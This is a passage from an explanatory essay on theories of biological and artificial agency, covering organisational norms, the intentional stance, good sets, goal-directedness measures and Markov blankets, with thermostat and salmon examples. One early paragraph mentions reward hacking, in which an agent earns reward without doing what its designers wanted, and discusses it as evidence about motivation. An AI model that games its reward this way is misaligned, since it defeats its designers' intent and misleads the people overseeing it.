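Critics object that history can't affect, and so can't explain, how an organ works today. But Barandiaran and Egbert deny that their own virtual norms have any causal effect, so the objection doesn't clearly favour their side.

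A designed robot has only derived norms on the organisational account. If it drives to its charger when its battery runs low, it is meeting a standard that its designers chose. If it doesn't reach the charger, it stops, but its parts don't decay as a starved bacterium's do, and someone can recharge it a year later. The contrast is imperfect, since some dormant organisms can also stop and start again. The selected-effects account has similar implications for most robots, but it could be extended to treat norms as a robot's own if its control program evolved through many generations of simulated selection. That history would make no difference on the organisational account.

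*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that only living agents truly generate their own motivation. According to the paper, the lack of such motivation in simulated agents predicts problems like reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. Reward hacking is weak evidence for this view, because a badly chosen reward would explain it whether or not the agent was alive.

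### Animals that act against their own survival

Pacific salmon stop eating when they enter fresh water, use up their reserves on the way upstream, and usually die within weeks of spawning. If staying alive were a salmon's only norm, spawning would be a mistake. Because the 2009 definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time, it oddly implies that a salmon is an agent when it dodges a bear but may not be one when it digs a nest for its eggs. The selected-effects account accommodates nest digging, since that is how the salmon's ancestors left descendants.

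A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears away part of her abdomen. One reply to this counterexample is that the relevant individual is the colony. Workers feed the queen and the larvae, the queen lays the eggs that become new workers, and neither lasts long without the other. The colony therefore looks much like the network in the definition, and losing a worker to save it resembles losing a skin cell. The drawback is that the goal of stinging then belongs to the colony. A worker that flees meets her own standard but not the colony's, and the definition doesn't determine which has priority.

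For salmon, the equivalent reply would appeal to the lineage, but a lineage fits the definition poorly. The parents die before the eggs hatch, so the young depend on the parents and not the other way round. One can describe spawning, hatching, growth and migration as a loop, but these stages happen to different fish or at different times, and no boundary encloses them. The reply also gives up most of what distinguished the organisational account, because a norm of keeping the lineage going will largely coincide with what natural selection has favoured.

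Barandiaran and colleagues leave room for people who risk their lives for a cause by saying that norms can also come from psychological and cultural forms of self-maintenance. A habit, for example, maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles behind it. *The enactive naturalization of normativity* (Mojica, 2021) describes a school of thought that sees biological, cognitive and social norms as continuous. Mojica argues that repeated dealings with other people create needs unrelated to staying alive. A firefighter who refuses to enter a burning house survives but may lose her standing, her job and her sense of who she is.

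Applying the theory to habits makes it much more plausible for human beings, but it also counts too many behaviours as following norms. Smoking maintains the habit of smoking, so a smoker who lights up would be following a norm. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama) responds that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that only a complex web of habits makes up an identity with norms of its own. But an addict's whole life can be organised around a drug, so taking it could still count as following a norm. There is also no known way to calculate the limits of such an identity, whereas one can calculate how much food a model cell needs.

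Choosing certain death is harder to explain than taking a risk. Someone who dies for a cause destroys her web of habits along with her body, so her sacrifice can't preserve either. It may preserve the movement she belonged to, but the norm then belongs to a larger system, as it did with the bee. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it is still the individual who takes up a social norm and acts on it. That is true, and it explains how the goal became hers, but it doesn't show that the goal came from maintaining herself.

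### From needing to "ought"

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda points out that the organisational account depends on inferring that a system ought to bring about certain states because they must occur for it to exist. This inference holds only if we also assume that the system ought to exist.

A candle flame helps to maintain the conditions it needs, because its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air. But a flame that goes out in a draught has not done anything wrong. Organisational theorists reply that a flame doesn't make its own wick, whereas a cell makes the enzymes and membranes that direct its flow of energy, and these depend on one another. This difference explains why one can speak of a broken part in a cell, but it is less clear why making one's own parts should turn a need into an obligation.

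Kant's strategy has the same problem. The rule against lying applies to people who want communication to be possible, and someone who doesn't want this could ask why the rule applies to them. The philosopher David Enoch raised this objection in 2006 against theories that derive norms from what it is to be an agent. He argued that a sceptic can ask what is wrong with being a "shmagent", something very like an agent that lacks the aims agents must have.

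Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo object on different grounds. They use Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule to argue that norms are essentially social and can't be private facts about an organism. An organisational theorist can answer that a bacterium's standard doesn't depend on what seems right to the bacterium, since it can swim the wrong way and die. But the critics can accept that the bacterium dies and still deny that it made an error.

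The organisational account does supply a standard for what an organism needs. A bacterium needs sugar because of its chemistry, regardless of any observer's purposes. If "the bacterium ought to swim towards the sugar" means only that it needs the sugar, the "ought" follows directly from the facts. But an organism's needs do not give anyone else a reason to help it. For example, a vet who kills a tapeworm does nothing wrong, even though the tapeworm then fails by its own standard.

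### Goals that survival does not require

Fulda also objects that many goals have little to do with survival. An animal can try to eat a particular insect, miss it and come to no harm. Barandiaran's grades of dysfunction help explain how organs can work badly without killing their owner, but they don't explain why catching this insect was a goal. Like any good set, the survival norm also forbids some outcomes without ranking the rest. In Barrett's terms, the early framework that grew out of the theory of autopoiesis was purely proscriptive.

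Barandiaran and Rama respond by nesting small goals within larger ones. Their example is an error that Jean Piaget studied in infants. A baby who has found a toy several times in one place watches an adult hide it in another, then reaches for the first place anyway. They explain the mistake as a failure to coordinate her goals with her movements, within a web of behaviour that has to hold together. This correctly describes what went wrong, but missing a toy threatens neither the baby nor her web of habits, so the standard she fails to meet seems to come from wanting the toy.

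Fulda compares the organisational account with an ecological one, which the philosopher Denis Walsh has developed. On the ecological account, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach and maintain despite disturbances, by changing its behaviour to suit the circumstances. Catching a gazelle is a goal for a cheetah because the cheetah would turn left if the gazelle jumped left. Spawning is also a goal, because a salmon that meets an obstacle will try another way past it, and the account doesn't require a goal to keep the salmon alive.

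A guided missile also follows its target when the target turns. Fulda excludes missiles because their designers set their goals, but an observer couldn't tell this from a missile's behaviour alone. Fulda accepts that the ecological account draws no strict line between agents and other systems, and proposes combining the two accounts. Physicists identify viscosity by how a liquid flows, and then explain it by the liquid's molecules. In the same way, biologists could identify an organism's goals from its behaviour, and then use its self-maintaining organisation to explain how a physical system can pursue them.

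Under this proposal, an organism must stay alive to pursue its goals, but those goals need not all be aimed at survival. A viability region is therefore an incomplete description of what a salmon is doing. A good set for its last weeks would also need a deadline for reaching the spawning ground, so that a salmon that is still alive but can no longer meet the deadline counts as having failed.

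## How does an observer choose the good set?

A biologist who includes a deadline in the salmon's good set has decided what counts as success for a salmon. Virgo and colleagues think every good set rests on such a decision. The dynamics of the coupled system are physical, so experiments can in principle test a description of them. But the good set specifies what should happen, and Virgo and colleagues don't expect that to be a physical property of the system.

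On this account, an observer chooses what to treat as the agent, what goal to attribute to it, and which regulating set to use to explain its success. In the earlier example, the observer might choose the small thermostat, the goal of keeping the room between 20 and 22 °C, and the four-state cycle. Another observer might attribute the wider goal of 19 to 23 °C, and would then have nine regulating sets to choose from.

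### The intentional stance

This view goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance towards a thermostat works out how its parts will move, while someone taking the design stance predicts its behaviour from its intended function. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as having beliefs and desires, and explains that it turns on the heater because it "wants" a warmer room and "thinks" the room is cold. Dennett held that the intentional stance is justified when it helps predict behaviour. Taking it is optional, but Virgo and colleagues follow Dennett in regarding the patterns that make it work as real features of the system.

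*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when a system can be treated as if it were an agent, and leaves open whether it really is one. An imaginary theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of sensor values, but not what it is for. The theorist invents an environment that sometimes gives a success signal, which the system cannot detect. This "teleo-environment" represents the goals and the beliefs about its surroundings that the theorist attributes to the system. The theorist may make this attribution if no other behaviour would have a better chance of producing at least one success.

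Because an observer attributes beliefs and goals together, very different combinations can fit the same behaviour. An observer could interpret a heater that is stuck off as wanting a cold room, or as wanting a warm room and believing that heating makes rooms colder. The definition of a good regulator avoids this particular problem because it uses the dynamics of a specified environment.

The theorist can use Bayes' rule to update the package as the system acts and senses, but must assume that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. Suppose the first step has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and leading to a place where action *A* would bring success again. Otherwise, it fails and leads to a place where only action *B* works. The system can't tell the two places apart. It should choose *B*, because *A* would help only if the system had already succeeded.

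In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the same researchers prove that any system whose behaviour involves no chance is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's behaviour makes later success impossible. For the thermostat, this environment could send random temperature readings and give the success signal with a probability of 10 per cent at each step, but never again once the heater broke the thermostat's switching rule. A thermostat that always follows the rule is certain to succeed eventually, while any other behaviour might break the rule before the first success. The same construction works for a clock, or for a heater that is stuck off.

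Random behaviour is never uniquely optimal if all behaviours are available. Because it is a mixture of other behaviours, its chance of success is an average of theirs, so one of them must do at least as well. An agent with limited memory can be an exception. For example, a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit may do best to turn off at random.

McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of no-go theorem, because being optimal for some goal does not distinguish one behaviour from another. They doubt that anyone would gain much by explaining a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly what it does or fail. But their framework cannot rank that explanation below a more natural one.

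### Specifications and hypotheses

If a room gets colder than the specified range, the designer concludes that the thermostat failed and keeps the range. The range itself can still be bad, for instance if it includes temperatures that the occupants hate, but studying the thermostat would not reveal this.

A biologist's good set is more like a hypothesis. If healthy animals regularly leave the set, the biologist should check whether the set is wrong before concluding that something is wrong with the animals.

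Watching successful behaviour is a poor way to find the limits, as Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They study algorithms that infer a robot's safety limits from an expert's demonstrations. In their example, a person drives through a forest without hitting a tree. The algorithm already has a reward function for the trip, and looks for rewarding routes that the driver never takes. They prove that, under idealised conditions, it learns the set of states from which the driver can no longer avoid hitting a tree, which is larger than the set of states where the driver hits one. A safe driver never enters either set, so avoiding either one produces the same behaviour.

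The heated room with a concrete floor has the same problem. An observer who saw a perfect controller in all 27 states of the viability kernel would have no reason to include the other eight good states in the good set. A room at 22 °C with a drift of +3 would seem as unacceptable as one at 25 °C.

The inferred limits also depend on what the controller can do. If it could change the drift by two per step instead of one, the room at 22 °C with a drift of +3 would be safe. Qadri and colleagues therefore warn against simply transferring learned limits to a system with different dynamics. Ashby's method of starting animals in many states avoids this problem when the goal is survival, because the experimenter can see which animals die. Most other goals have no such obvious sign of failure.

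### How little behaviour rules out

Every agent is a good regulator when the good set is its whole state space, and in a finite deterministic system any good set that contains a cycle also works.

In the model room, the temperature always stays between 18 and 24 °C. If the observer counts that whole range as good, every controller succeeds. If the observer counts only 18 °C as good, a heater that is stuck off succeeds and the working thermostat fails.

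With seven possible temperatures, an observer could choose from 128 sets, including the empty one. The working thermostat is a good regulator for the 16 sets that contain 20, 21 and 22 °C. The heater that is stuck off is a good regulator for the 64 sets that contain 18 °C, because the room cools to that temperature and stays there. The number of goals a system can meet therefore doesn't indicate how much of an agent it is.

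Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could try to eliminate the observer by studying every possible goal, every way of dividing the system, and every way of meeting the goal. For a fixed division of a finite system, however, the cycles determine the whole list of achievable good sets. The list therefore adds nothing to a description of the dynamics, and it doesn't pick out any one set as the agent's goal.

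Even this list assumes that the agent is succeeding. If the agent might be failing, the observer can't rule out any good set from behaviour alone, because the working thermostat could be aiming for 18 °C and failing to reach it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from the three conditions in *Defining Agency* and treat adapting to a goal as a separate, fourth condition. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments a reference frame. For example, a fixed rule that gives a different action in each situation counts as adaptive if any change of action is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

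They give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C, which could have the goal of doing so. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng's result, from work on inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy then earns the maximum of zero. A good set that contains every state is the equivalent for viability.

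Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish that. A zero reward is consistent with any behaviour only because it makes no predictions, which is a good reason to prefer another explanation. They mention several principles for choosing between goals, including simplicity and usefulness, but leave open which can be defended. Speed also depends on a reference frame, yet people who use the same one can agree on how fast a car is going.

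### Testing a proposed good set

An observer can ask whether a proposed good set is trivial. The table shows four tests applied to the model room. It includes a timer, which has no sensor and turns the heater on and off at alternate steps. If the room starts at 20 °C with the heater on, the timer keeps it alternating between 20 and 21 °C.

| Agent and good range | Does a stuck heater also succeed? | Largest *R* compared with *G* | Does the room return if pushed out? | Gain in predicting the heater |
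|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 20 to 22 °C | no | 4 of 6 states | yes | 0.5 bits per step |
| Thermostat, 18 to 24 °C | yes | 14 of 14 states | it can't leave | none |
| Heater stuck off, 18 °C only | yes | 1 of 1 state | yes | 1 bit per step |
| Timer, 20 to 22 °C | no | 4 of 6 states | no | 0.5 bits per step |

The first test replaces the agent with an inert one. It shows that the range of 18 to 24 °C is trivial, as it would for a thermostat with a cut wire in mild weather. But the observer has to choose the replacement, and the result can depend on that choice. The timer can keep the room between 20 and 22 °C, but a stuck heater can't. Replacing a doorstop with another motionless object of the same shape makes no difference, but removing it lets the door close. For an organism whose good set consists of living states, an inert replacement would be a corpse, which is already outside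 the set. Disabling one ability, such as a bacterium's swimming, is more informative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling is a more selective test of the same kind, since it removes only the match between the agent's information and its surroundings.

Comparing the size of *R* with that of *G* shows how many states in *G* eventually lead out of it. This is useful for judging safety, but it's a poor test of whether the goal is trivial, because *R* equals *G* in both trivial cases. It also doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the timer, whose largest regulating sets contain the same four states.

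Comparing *G* with the whole state space helps more. The range of 20 to 22 °C contains 6 of the thermostat's 14 joint states, while 18 to 24 °C contains them all. However, the comparison depends on which states the modeller includes. If the model covered 0 to 40 °C, the range of 18 to 24 °C would no longer contain every state, although the thermostat would be the same. In a continuous state space, the modeller also has to choose how to measure volume.

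An observer can tell the thermostat from the timer by pushing the system out of the set. If someone cools the room to 18 °C, the thermostat returns it to the set, but the timer leaves it alternating between 18 and 19 °C. Recovery alone does not rule out the heater that is stuck off, because a warmed room will cool to 18 °C again.

### Target sets and basins of attraction

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) makes recovery central to its definition of optimisation. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. Like the good set, the target set is defined over the whole system, so the definition doesn't require separating the part that optimises from the part that changes.

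Flint's examples of optimising systems include builders at work on a house, who will put back a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A capped bottle of water is not one either. It is a good regulator if *G* contains the states with all the water inside, because the water stays there. But the target is as large as the basin, and a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

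If the target is simply being alive, an organism resembles the bottle, since dead organisms don't come back to life. The definition works better with a narrower target. For a tree, Flint chooses the configurations in which it is fully grown, and the basin contains every configuration with a viable seed or tree. A tree cut off at the base is still in the basin if it can sprout a new trunk. Flint describes a system that leaves its basin as dying, so a viability boundary corresponds more closely to the edge of the basin than to the edge of the target.

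A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also an optimising system, but a weak one. A barrier would stop it, whereas a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. This is a reason to rank a thermostat above a heater that is stuck off. The unheated room returns to 18 °C only while the weather stays the same, but a thermostat with enough power can keep the room within its range in many kinds of weather.

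The observer still has to decide which disturbances matter. The robot makes the system less vulnerable to barriers but more vulnerable to cut wires and changes to its code. Whether a system recovers also depends on the chosen target. Flint describes a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate, and claims that it recovers if someone overwrites the estimate with any other number. But changing the estimate to −5 would make it settle at about −1.414, which counts as recovery only if the target includes the negative root.

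Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a new target and leave it just as robust. Changing one sign in the robot's code might make it take the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, but no such change would redirect a ball rolling on its own. This test can show that part of the system determines the target, but not how far from the target counts as failure.

### Does the goal improve prediction?

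MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify Dennett's criterion. They work out how an agent would behave if it had a given goal and were otherwise as random as possible, allowing for different levels of competence. The score is how much better this predicts the agent's actions than assuming that all actions are equally likely.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves one way. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does scores 1 bit. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from working against it. An agent that can't affect whether a goal is met scores zero for that goal.

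The last column of the table uses this method. The goal of 20 to 22 °C predicts that the heater will be on at 20 and off at 22, but allows either at 21, so it predicts half of the thermostat's actions. The range of 18 to 24 °C predicts none of them, because it doesn't rule any out.

The heater that is stuck off gets the highest score because an observer who assumes its goal is 18 °C correctly predicts that it will never heat the room. But an observer could predict this equally well by assuming only that the heater is always off. If the comparison were with an observer who already knew how often each heater was on, the stuck heater would score zero and the thermostat would still score half a bit. The stuck heater would also score zero if the observer treated the fault as part of the environment, so that the agent's actions had no effect.

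Scores also depend on which variables the goal may involve. An observer could choose the four joint states of the thermostat's cycle as the good set and predict every action. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic agent gets the maximum score for the goal of acting as it does. They suggest leaving the agent's actions out of the goal or penalising complicated goals. Restricting the good set to temperatures leaves out the thermostat's actions.

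The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can also be narrower than the one its designer intended. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As they widened the region from one square to four, the optimal agent's score for the actual goal fell, because more behaviours would have achieved it. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares, as if only those were its goal. Similarly, someone watching the thermostat would probably infer a range of 20 to 22 °C even if its designer would have accepted 19 to 23.

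Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can test these possibilities by swapping the cheese for olives, but finer distinctions always remain. They conclude that a score measures only how well a model fits a system. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because some models fit better than others. Once observers agree on the replacement, the disturbances, the way of counting states, and the variables and baseline for prediction, each test has a factual answer.

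Looking inside the agent might reduce the need for such agreement. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that other classifiers failed to identify from the networks' weights which task each had learned. This is only limited evidence against the approach, since a different method might have worked. The thermostat's switching temperatures are easy to find by inspection, but they don't determine whether the room should be allowed to reach 23 °C.

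Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, object that frameworks like that of Virgo and colleagues describe successful regulators without explaining how they arise. They want to separate the variables an observer uses to summarise a system from those the system uses. In *E. coli*, rising temperature turns down the genes for respiration before oxygen runs out. When the usual relationship between temperature and oxygen is reversed, the bacteria can evolve a weaker link between temperature and these genes, which suggests that the response anticipates a loss of oxygen and is not just a side effect of heat. Such evidence gives a biologist good reason to include oxygen in a model of the cell's success. The biologist still needs other evidence to decide how little oxygen is too little, and whether success means surviving or leaving descendants.

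## Where does the agent end and its environment begin?

One version of the small thermostat had a dial with a warmer and a cooler setting. The dial counted as part of the thermostat, but an observer could just as well count it as part of the room, making its setting an input to the thermostat, like the temperature.

### What moves with the boundary

Grouping this system's three variables (switch, dial and temperature) differently changes only the description of the agent. The 28 joint states and the update map stay the same, so the trajectories do too. A good range of 19 to 22 °C contains the same joint states under every grouping. The regulating sets also stay the same, since they depend only on the good set and the update map.

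| What counts as the agent | Its number of states | What it senses | How it acts | Would an inert replacement succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch and dial | 4 | temperature | heats or doesn't | no |
| Switch | 2 | temperature and dial setting | heats or doesn't | no |
| Dial | 2 | nothing | sets the switching temperatures | yes |
| Room | 7 | whether the heater is on | supplies a temperature | yes, if stuck at a good temperature |

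The last column repeats a test from the previous section. If the heater is stuck, the room goes to 18 or 24 °C, which is out of range. But the dial is already inert, and the room can stay in range at either setting. The same goal in the same system therefore looks trivial under one boundary but not under another.

The last row is odd, but the definition allows it. An observer can say that the room regulates the thermostat by getting warmer and cooler, which keeps the thermostat switching on and off. The good set consists of joint states, so it belongs no more to the thermostat than to the room. Denying that the room is the regulator requires a reason from outside the definition, such as the fact that someone designed the thermostat to control the room. The boundary also determines whether an agent regulates itself or its surroundings. If the agent is the whole heated house, it regulates itself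 when it keeps its rooms warm, as a mammal does when it controls its body temperature.

Ashby described a similar exercise in 1962. A large dynamical system with fixed laws runs until it settles into a small fraction of its possible states, but one that still allows varied behaviour. If we then split the system in two and call one part the organism and the other the environment, we will find the organism "peculiarly able to survive" the environment's disturbances. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, find the passage ambiguous. Ashby may mean that there is no real distinction between organism and environment, or that an apparent distinction is as good as a real one.

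### When the boundary changes the answer

Abel and colleagues use an example from the physicist Niels Bohr to show that the boundary between agent and environment can depend on the activity. Someone can treat a stick as part of their arm when using it to feel their way through a dark room, but will treat it as an object when examining it. In reinforcement learning, the choice of boundary determines which system is being discussed, and it also affects quantities that seem to describe the task itself.

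Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, starts with a program that learns to play a video game and shrinks each screen image before processing it. The shrinking can count as part of the game or the agent without changing how the program behaves. But this choice determines what the states are, so it can change the value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each state.

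In Jiang's smallest example, the learner meets situation A or B with equal probability and has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner ignores the difference between A and B and always predicts 0.5. If the step that ignores the difference is part of the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, so the prediction is always wrong. If that step is part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and 0.5 is correct. The learner's average reward is 0.5 under both descriptions. A standard kind of theorem guarantees at least 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, which is uninformative because no reward is negative. Jiang shows how to replace the theorem's assumptions with ones that don't depend on the boundary.

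The best policy can change as well. Suppose an agent's early choices set the probability, between 0.5 and 1, that it ends up in room A rather than room B. One button gives a reward of 1 in room A, and another gives the same reward in room B. An agent that can't tell the rooms apart should make room A as likely as possible and then press A's button. An agent that can tell them apart always gets the reward, so its early choices don't matter. Jiang uses an example like this to show that demonstrations by a perfectly informed expert can be useless to a learner with less information.

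At the extreme, the observer can put the outcomes of all future random events into the environment's starting state, so that nothing random happens later. The best policy is then that of an agent that knows every outcome in advance. Some game-playing programs in effect use this boundary when they search ahead from a saved copy of the game's memory, including the state of its random-number generator.

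The average reward of a fixed policy from fixed starting conditions does not depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times. Regulating sets do not depend on the boundary either, since their definition also takes the agent's behaviour as given. The viability kernel does, because it depends on which parts of the system are free to vary. In the room with the concrete floor, the kernel has 27 states if the controller can choose among three actions. If the observer counts a particular controller's rule as part of the environment, no choice remains, and the kernel is the largest regulating set for that rule, which may be much smaller.

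### Markov blankets

The best-known way to look for a boundary in the system itself uses Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl described in 1988. Each arrow in the graph below represents a direct influence.

outside temperature → room temperature ← heater

room temperature → thermometer reading

Someone who knows the room temperature learns nothing more about the thermometer reading from the outside temperature or the state of the heater, so the room temperature is the reading's Markov blanket. The heater's blanket has to include both the room temperature and the outside temperature. Suppose the heater runs at random, whatever the weather. Its state is then unrelated to the outside temperature, but the two become related for someone who knows the room temperature, because a warm room on a freezing day suggests that the heater is on. A variable where two arrows meet, like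 the room temperature, is called a collider.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made blankets central to the free energy principle, a theory of how living things persist. The theory divides a system into internal states *i*, external states *e* and blanket states *b*. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of a bacterium, whose internal states include those of its cytoplasm and ribosomes. The blanket condition is

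*p*(*i*, *e* | *b*) = *p*(*i* | *b*) *p*(*e* | *b*),

which means that once the blanket states are known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. The blanket has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston connects this independence to sparse influences, in which the inside and outside do not affect each other directly. If the system also has a steady state and meets a further condition, its internal states look as though they are inferring what is happening outside.

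Even if a perfect blanket marked an edge between the thermostat and the room, it would not show which of them is the agent. The equation stays the same if we swap the internal and external states, and so do the usual constraints on influence if we also swap the sensory and active states.

Critics also doubt that blankets are common. Pearl's rule for reading a blanket off a graph assumes that the arrows form no loops, but an agent and its environment affect each other in a loop. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues that the free energy principle took its intuitions from graphs without loops, and that they do not carry over simply to systems out of equilibrium. They can fail, for example, when two rooms exchange heat only through a shared wall. If the wall was hot an hour ago, it warmed both rooms. It may have cooled since, but both rooms are still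 warm, so their temperatures are related in a way that the wall's present temperature doesn't account for.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) examines linear systems, the mathematically easiest case, and finds that many have no Markov blanket. Systems with very weak coupling satisfy the blanket condition approximately. The paper's exception is a system in which agent and environment interact fully symmetrically, but such symmetry is not typical of sensing and acting.

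*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) distinguishes a condition on which states influence which from a condition on statistical independence. Early versions of the theory treated the two as one. The paper proves that neither condition implies the other, and that the original argument does not establish that internal states encode beliefs about the outside. It accepts that later versions make a different proposal, to which this criticism does not apply.

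One reply is to use the blanket's whole history instead of its present state. Someone who knows that the wall was hot an hour ago can explain why both rooms are warm. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses such histories to find objects and sort them into types. Two objects are of the same type if their boundaries behave alike, whatever is inside, so a mechanical and an electronic thermostat could count as the same type. But histories can contain colliders too. If both rooms heat the same part of the wall, a rise in its temperature means that at least one of them is warm, which links the rooms again. The method needs each part of the boundary to respond directly to only one side.

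### A test on chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the blanket condition on a simulation of two reacting chemicals. The first makes more of itself from the second and forms spots, which grow, divide, compete for the second chemical and die. Using about 96,000 observations, Pearson measured how strongly the concentration in a spot's core depended on the concentration just outside the spot.

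Pearson took the blanket to be the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge. Conditioning on this flow should have removed the dependence between the spot and its surroundings, but it raised the dependence by 73 per cent. The flow is a collider, because it depends on the concentrations on both sides of the edge. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge instead lowered the dependence by only 19 per cent. A band of the surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius almost completely separated the spot from what lay beyond it.

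Pearson then repeated the test on discs of the same size where there was no spot. A band separated these discs from their surroundings too, and a thinner one was enough. The thick band therefore separates a spot from its surroundings because chemicals diffuse only short distances in a given time, not because of anything special about spots. Pearson also had to find the spots by another method, based on their concentration, before testing whether they had blankets.

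This supports the objection by Raja and colleagues that one can fit a blanket to almost any system after the fact. Defenders can argue that the thick band counts as a blanket because blankets may be approximate or have some thickness, but empty patches also meet this condition, so it cannot be used to detect organisms. The test does not rule out every version of the theory, because Pearson's equations have no randomness and the measurements use single moments rather than histories.

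### Boundaries that a system makes for itself

In the theory of autopoiesis, the boundary encloses a network of processes that sustain one another. Di Paolo and colleagues object to claims that a Markov blanket is a statistical version of this idea, because a system can have a blanket without doing anything to produce it, whereas a cell has to keep making its membrane.

They also argue that the membrane is part of the network, not its edge. Other processes help separate the cell from its surroundings, such as the CRISPR system that bacteria use to fight viruses. A cell also doesn't need to be statistically screened off from its environment. Ionizing radiation can reach its interior without acting through any sensor, and the cell may repair the damage and survive.

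Self-production distinguishes a cell from its surroundings, because the cell's processes make the cell and nothing comparable makes the pond around it. It does not help with a thermostat and a room, since neither makes itself. It can also leave the agent's boundary unclear. Animals need the oxygen that plants produce, and plants use the carbon dioxide that animals breathe out, so mutual dependence alone would allow one network that contains them all. An observer who wants to draw the boundary around an individual organism needs a further rule, perhaps based on how quickly a process fails without the others.

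Another proposal is to find an agent's borders from the pattern of causes. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, studied simulated creatures with up to eight on/off nodes (two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes). The creatures evolved over 30,000 generations to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. The researchers traced the causes of each movement back up to 15 steps. Successful creatures with only one sensor relied more on their hidden nodes than those with two, because they needed more memory for the same task.

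In this experiment, the researchers chose in advance which nodes made up the creature. They suggest a stricter definition, in which an agent must define and maintain its own stable causal borders, and its actions must originate within them. They propose finding these borders with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Roughly, the method finds the cut through each group of nodes that least disrupts how the group's parts constrain one another. A group has a border if its least disruptive cut is more disruptive than that of any overlapping group.

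If applied only to the creature's own nodes, this method could put a border around hidden nodes but not around the whole creature. Nothing inside the creature directly affects its sensors, and its motors affect nothing inside it because the simulation resets them at every step. A border around hidden nodes may be reasonable for a brain, but it leaves out the sensors and motors.

### Agents that move and exchange matter

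Animals replace their molecules and move around, so no fixed collection of matter or fixed region of space can be the agent for long. Biehl (2018) argues in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that a fixed set of variables is also too restrictive. A variable such as the state of one grid square exists in every possible history, but an organism may appear in only some of them.

Biehl looks instead for patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For a given way of cutting the pattern into parts, the score is the logarithm of

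*p*(whole pattern) / (*p*(part 1) × *p*(part 2) × …).

Suppose two squares are each on half the time, and always together. The pattern in which both are on has a probability of 0.5, while the product of its parts' probabilities is 0.25, so the score is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. If the squares were independent, the score would be 0. Biehl takes the lowest score over all possible ways of dividing the pattern into parts, so a pattern with even one unrelated part does not count as a single entity.

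This approach helps when two gliders collide and one comes out, because a pattern that already extends through time doesn't have to be matched from one moment to the next. Methods that identify objects separately at each moment do require matching, and this doesn't clearly determine which glider survived. Biehl notes that the Markov blankets in Friston's 2013 paper have the same problem. But the approach requires a lot of calculation. There are about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to divide even the 22 squares of a glider at a single moment, and Biehl calculates the patterns only for systems of two on/off variables. The score also identifies entities that are not agents, such as soap bubbles.

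Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for agents by trying different divisions of a system and looking for those in which one part has a lot of information that helps it persist. With 20 variables, there are about a million ways to choose that part, and each requires a scrambling calculation.

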